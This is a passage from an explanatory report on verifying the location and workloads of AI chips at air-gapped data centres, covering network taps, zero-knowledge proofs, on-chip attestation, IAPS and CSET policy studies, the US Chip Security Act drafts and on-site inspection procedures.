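These designs keep customers' data on site or encrypted, but most of them do not suit a site that allows no outbound connection. The hashes form a continuous outbound stream, which would be about 64 megabytes per second for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs and one hash for every 100 packets. Harack and colleagues list an air gap as one way to seal a data centre, with couriers carrying encrypted files and their keys separately, but they say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify such a site.

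An air-gapped site could reduce the stream of hashes to one hash a day. A sealed recorder would hash the day's hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one remained. A visiting inspector could copy that final hash onto paper as 64 characters. To prove later that a piece of traffic belonged to that day, the operator would need to supply only 38 other hashes. The operator could calculate the final hash itself, so the hash could not carry a hidden message. MIRI suggests that taps sign similar summaries, to stop the operator from dropping hashes on their way out, and leaves open whether the verifier should have a representative inside the site.

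The verdict needs more care because the verifier's computer in the sealed room handles the model's weights and could leak information through it. The three-way comparison stops the computer from issuing a false result, but the computer can still choose whether to cause a disagreement, which lets it send one bit per verdict. With 299 separate verdicts a day, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key within a day. A single verdict on the whole batch would limit the leak to one bit, like the light on a nuclear information barrier.

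A one-bit answer can still reveal a secret if the verifier chooses the question. MIRI's room could run any screening program, and a dishonest verifier could disguise "does this model have more than 100 layers?" as a test of compliance. The operator would want to read every program before it runs, but could then prepare for the tests. Harack and colleagues recommend research into ways to prove that a secret test does only what its author claims.

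Their design also gives the verifier some leverage. The operator's data centre could encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, so that the operator could not use the model until the verifier released its key. A developer that had spent heavily on training would have a strong reason to resolve the verifier's doubts quickly. However, a verifier could also invent doubts as a pretext for withholding its key.

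### Replacing the room with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. It would let the verifier check mathematically that a model produced a given result without seeing the model's weights. The operator would create the proof on its own equipment, so the verifier's devices would never handle the secret data, and an inspector could carry the proof out on a disk.

Each proof takes a lot of computing, but the total is tolerable if the cluster proves only a sample of its work. MIRI cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the cluster's work broke the rules. MIRI expects a model 100 times larger to need about ten times as much computing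 per proof. Current systems also reveal the model's general structure, and they use whole-number arithmetic that does not exactly match the arithmetic AI chips use.

### Measuring on the chip instead

An AI chip could record its own work and sign a certificate of what it ran. This gives the most complete view, because the chip has access to all the code and data, while a tap shows only what passes along a cable and cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and lets the chip prove to an outsider what software it is running. Harack and colleagues consider it one of two workable foundations for their system, alongside network hardware. They warn that adding new features to chips would take several years.

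The disadvantage is that the verifier must trust a chip that a rival may have designed, made or tampered with. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A tap is a separate box, so an engineer can swap a faulty one. MIRI goes further and advises researchers to stop trying to make complex processors that two rival states could both trust. Baker and colleagues would use both approaches, because an operator would then have to defeat two unrelated systems.

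On-chip measurement also requires an outbound message, because the certificate has to reach the verifier. A signature can hide information, whereas the operator can check that a hash contains nothing extra by recalculating it.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Companies already sell network taps that work at the necessary speeds. The German stock exchange uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed, but it runs on a switch that an attacker could reprogram. When MIRI wrote its overview in 2026, nobody had built the fixed-circuit version that it recommends.

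Cankaya and colleagues have tested their gateway only as a software simulation, which handled 39 million bits per second. The full data centre in their example would need about 320 billion, about 8,000 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to close the gap, and calculate that 13% of a $4,000 programmable chip could do all the hashing. The sealed room with three rival computers and the neutral data centre exist only as designs. The theory behind taps placed between chips is still incomplete. Baker and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to tell from the recorded traffic whether a cluster ran only its declared program.

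## What policy studies and legislation say about air-gapped sites

Sealed rooms and traffic gateways still exist mostly as designs, so the officials who drafted rules in 2026 had to choose among simpler methods. Policy studies usually rank pings first and physical inspections second, but of the two, only inspections work at a site with no outbound connection.

### Why the studies prefer pings

The argument for pings, in which a server times the chip's reply, comes largely from a 2024 IAPS report that compared them with two other kinds of method. In one, the chip works out its position from outside signals such as GPS and sends the answer to a verifier. In the other, it reports which phone masts or wifi routers it can detect. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres and the phone-mast method to between 50 and 500 metres, while pings can be off by 10 to 1,000 km. IAPS still preferred pings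 because an owner can falsify the other two much more easily. An error of a few hundred kilometres matters little when a regulator only wants to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country.

IAPS thought GPS was probably good enough for a company under strict government supervision that feared being caught, but not for an owner with even a moderate incentive to cheat. It also warned that technically advanced adversaries could manipulate pings.

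All three families end with a message to the verifier, so the ranking applies only partly to a receive-only chip. IAPS judged GPS as a way to report a position, whereas a receive-only chip uses the position to decide whether to run. The report mentions "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. A milder version would slow the chip's links to other chips until the owner provided an explanation. IAPS left the engineering of both to others. Its criticisms of GPS apply less to Galileo and Iridium, although neither prevents someone from relaying its signals to a chip elsewhere.

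IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer gives a similar figure for the firmware update, but it comes from researchers at the same institute, so it is not independent support. At $25,000 a year for each landmark server, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, far fewer than the 100 to 500 in the other published estimate. Part of the gap may be because showing that chips are outside one country takes fewer servers than locating them anywhere in the world.

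In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, CSET is less optimistic about the cost, calling it "feasible but non-trivial". CSET judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. It considered only pings and physical inspections among the most feasible methods, and expects pings to be cheaper as the number of chips grows. It therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

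CSET expects pings to help modestly, by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

The ranking changes at an air-gapped site, where pings are impossible. If CSET's criteria are read in their ordinary sense, an inspection does well on the first three but is hard to repeat often. A receive-only chip does poorly on those three because it sends a distant regulator nothing to verify, but it can repeat its check every week at almost no cost.

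Some of CSET's advice would still help air-gapped sites. It would let each responsible company choose its own verification method during a trial period, which leaves room for inspections. It would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and inspectors need a list of those locations. CSET wants a certified third party to run the ping servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That might reassure an operator who distrusts the chip maker, but the operator would still have to let a message out of the site.

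Scher and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at MIRI, considered rival states rather than smugglers in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concluded that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that location checks by the chip itself probably need better protection against tampering. Most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. They argued that physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for better chips.

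One method they consider promising also needs no access to the operator's code. The verifier would limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and an external link that is fast enough for text answers but too slow for training across several groups. An inspector could check the wiring and the limiting device on site.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept

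The US Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025, would require every exported AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, the mechanism need not be on the chip. An August 2025 draft by Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, gives four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certificates that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the US (or a subsidiary) that has continuous, secure control of them
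- pings through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce decides can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The first two options need no data link. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as the option that protects air-gapped data centres. Certificates would suit an American cloud company with an offline site abroad, but not a foreign ministry that runs its own cluster.

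The wording of the Chip Security Act has changed several times. The original bill would have had officials study ways to check what chips compute and to impair smuggled ones, possibly with a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a new version to the annual defence bill.

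| Version | Deadline for the first mechanisms | What they must show | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, original | 180 days | Location | Study of workload checks and of ways to impair smuggled chips |
| August 2025, draft | One year | Location | No such study; no requirement for kill switches |
| March 2026, committee text | One year | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip | Companies must report failed checks |
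| June 2026, defence amendment | One year | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip | Study due first, within 210 days; the rules "may" make companies report failed checks |

The June text also accepts certificates from any entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The certifying company must control how chips are repaired and discarded. Otherwise, an operator could write off a working chip as broken and sell it.

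The June text includes a rule for interpreting the Act that matters for self-disabling chips. Under this rule, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only inside a set area.) The same rule covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

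On a plain reading, the passage would still let a manufacturer sell a chip that stops working outside an approved country, and let a customer choose to buy it. But an exporter would have a strong argument against any regulation under the Act that made such chips compulsory. The receive-only design with a satellite receiver and a protected clock falls under both parts of the passage, because it stops the chip and needs new hardware. A licence enforced by firmware avoids the hardware problem but still stops the chip.

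A receive-only chip is also hard to reconcile with this text's requirement that the mechanism enable "reliable verification" of whether somebody has diverted the chip, because such a chip cannot send data. The August draft's fourth category might allow it, but the Secretary would have to accept factory tests of the lock in place of evidence about each chip in use.

Audits are therefore the most practical way for an air-gapped site to comply. The June text would let the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by company, so the department could ask ordinary data centres for pings and audit isolated ones. It also requires the Secretary to propose how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. It does not direct the Secretary to regulate chips inside the US, so a classified cluster there would probably be unaffected.

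### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers.

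Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted to include, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the bill's text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill contained new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week.

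On 8 December 2026, chip tracking was in the defence bill but was not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld do not name the Chip Security Act or describe the mechanisms that the final text accepts, so its wording can only be inferred from the June version. If the June deadlines survived and the bill became law that month, the first mechanisms would be compulsory by December 2027. Stronger ones could take until December 2030, because the Secretary would have two years to study them and another two to require them.

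Rehman calls these periods far too long, but notes that they are upper limits. Rehman also objects that the Act would allow the department to keep a record of each chip's location and user but not require it to. Without such a record, an inspector would have to rely on the operator's own list.

### The dispute over outbound channels

The proposal caused distrust long before Congress was ready to vote on it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors and publicly opposed adding back doors or kill switches.

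Some opponents compared the bill to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that let law enforcement read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check doesn't decrypt anything, and that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This reasonably answers fears of constant government surveillance, but it does little to reassure an operator who also distrusts the company or worries that other data could leave by the same route.

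The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different objection, that the mechanisms could make chips easier to attack. The drafts only partly address this. The August 2025 version of the bill did not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which protects owners less. Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, lengthened the deadlines, but presents this as an assumption.

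In November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's original sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Newsroom America, which summarised the report, said the industry opposed the bill. If the account is right, NVIDIA resisted the bill for policy reasons rather than technical ones.

NVIDIA's products are consistent with that account. In December 2025 the company presented its fleet-monitoring software as optional for customers. A year later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies. The new rule doesn't cover owners who keep the chips for private use.

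The dispute could lead to more air-gapped sites. An operator who believes a chip contains a tracker and a remote off-switch has a good reason to disconnect it, because an air gap stops the chip from sending reports or receiving shutdown commands over the network. Pings would then reach fewer chips, and inspectors would have more sites to visit.

### Checking the chips in person

An inspector can bring the ping inside the building. The following procedure is an illustration:

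1. The regulator gives the inspector a list of the chips that should be at the site, with the public key of each.
2. On arrival, the inspector chooses chips at random, finds them by serial number and connects a small battery-powered tester to each one by a short cable.
3. The tester sends the chip a fresh nonce. The chip signs it, and the tester checks the signature against the list.
4. The inspector writes down how many chips passed and leaves the tester behind, so that the operator can destroy it.

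Recording only the total limits the leak to about 8 bits for 300 chips, whereas recording a separate result for each chip could leak 300 bits. If a chip failed, the inspector would have to reveal more, but both sides could first investigate the failure inside the building.

The inspector can test a random sample rather than every chip. As with a cluster's records, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap if 1% of the chips are missing. At 30 seconds each, they would take two and a half hours. If only ten chips out of 10,000 are missing, the same chance requires about 2,600 tests, which would take about 22 hours.

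A cheating operator could fill the empty slots with dummy boards that forward each nonce through a hidden cable to the real chip. Timing the replies helps detect this, much more than it does over the internet. If an honest chip takes one millisecond to sign, give or take ten microseconds, and the tester allows ten extra microseconds, the real chip can be at most 1.5 km away. It could still be in another building on the same campus, so the inspector should also look at the boards and trace their cables.

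Timing the responses does not help if the operator has extracted the chips' private keys, because one cheap computer inside the rack could then respond in place of hundreds of missing chips. Scher and Thiergart call protecting these keys the main security problem for remote location checks, and the same problem affects local checks.

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could expose such a substitute. The manufacturer could record small physical differences between chips before export, and the inspector could measure them again on site. The measurement would probably require running a test program on the chip, which is more intrusive than asking for a signature. The operator would want to clear the chip's memory first and compare the results inside the building.

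Tee and Happel's abstract does not give the number of chips they tested, and a small test cannot rule out a high error rate, even with a perfect score. After 30 attempts with no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, which would mean that about 29 of 300 honest chips would fail. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without an error. They would also have to test chips that had aged, run hot or come from an operator who was trying to imitate another chip. Until then, a mismatched fingerprint justifies inspecting the server but is not evidence of fraud.

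### What can happen between visits

An inspection shows where the chips are on one day. If the operator knows the dates, it can lend or rent out chips after one visit and put them back before the next. Unannounced visits make this risky. If they come at random, at an average of v a year, the chance that none falls during an absence of t years is

P = e^(−v × t)

The table assumes that each visit would reveal any missing chip.

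| Visits a year | Longest absence that fits between fixed dates | Chance that random visits miss a three-month absence | Chance that random visits miss a one-year absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 78% | 37% |
| 2 | 6 months | 61% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 months | 37% | 2% |
| 12 | 1 month | 5% | Under 0.001% |

A regulator would want both fixed and random visits. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors already combine them. A fixed annual visit guarantees that no chip can be away for longer than a year without discovery, whereas one random visit a year would miss more than a third of year-long absences. Random visits deter short absences, but they have to come at very short notice, because even a day's warning could be enough to fly some chips back.

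Neither schedule would recover chips that a smuggler has sold for good. If a shell company imported them and then disappeared, the inspector would find an empty building, perhaps months after the chips had left. The visit would still give investigators a date by which the chips were gone and the name of the company that received them.

At an air-gapped site, the cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest could record to sealed storage, and the inspector would watch the footage in the building at the next visit. The footage would reveal chips that had left and come back between visits. The operator would want the cameras pointed at the doors and not at the racks, because malicious software can send data through a server's blinking lights, which a camera could record.

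Servers could also monitor each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that repeatedly check, without GPS, that neighbouring machines are still present. No message needs to leave the site, and an inspector could later read a signed log of when each machine stopped responding. An operator could defeat this by moving the whole group together, but would have to get racks weighing more than a tonne past the cameras at the door.
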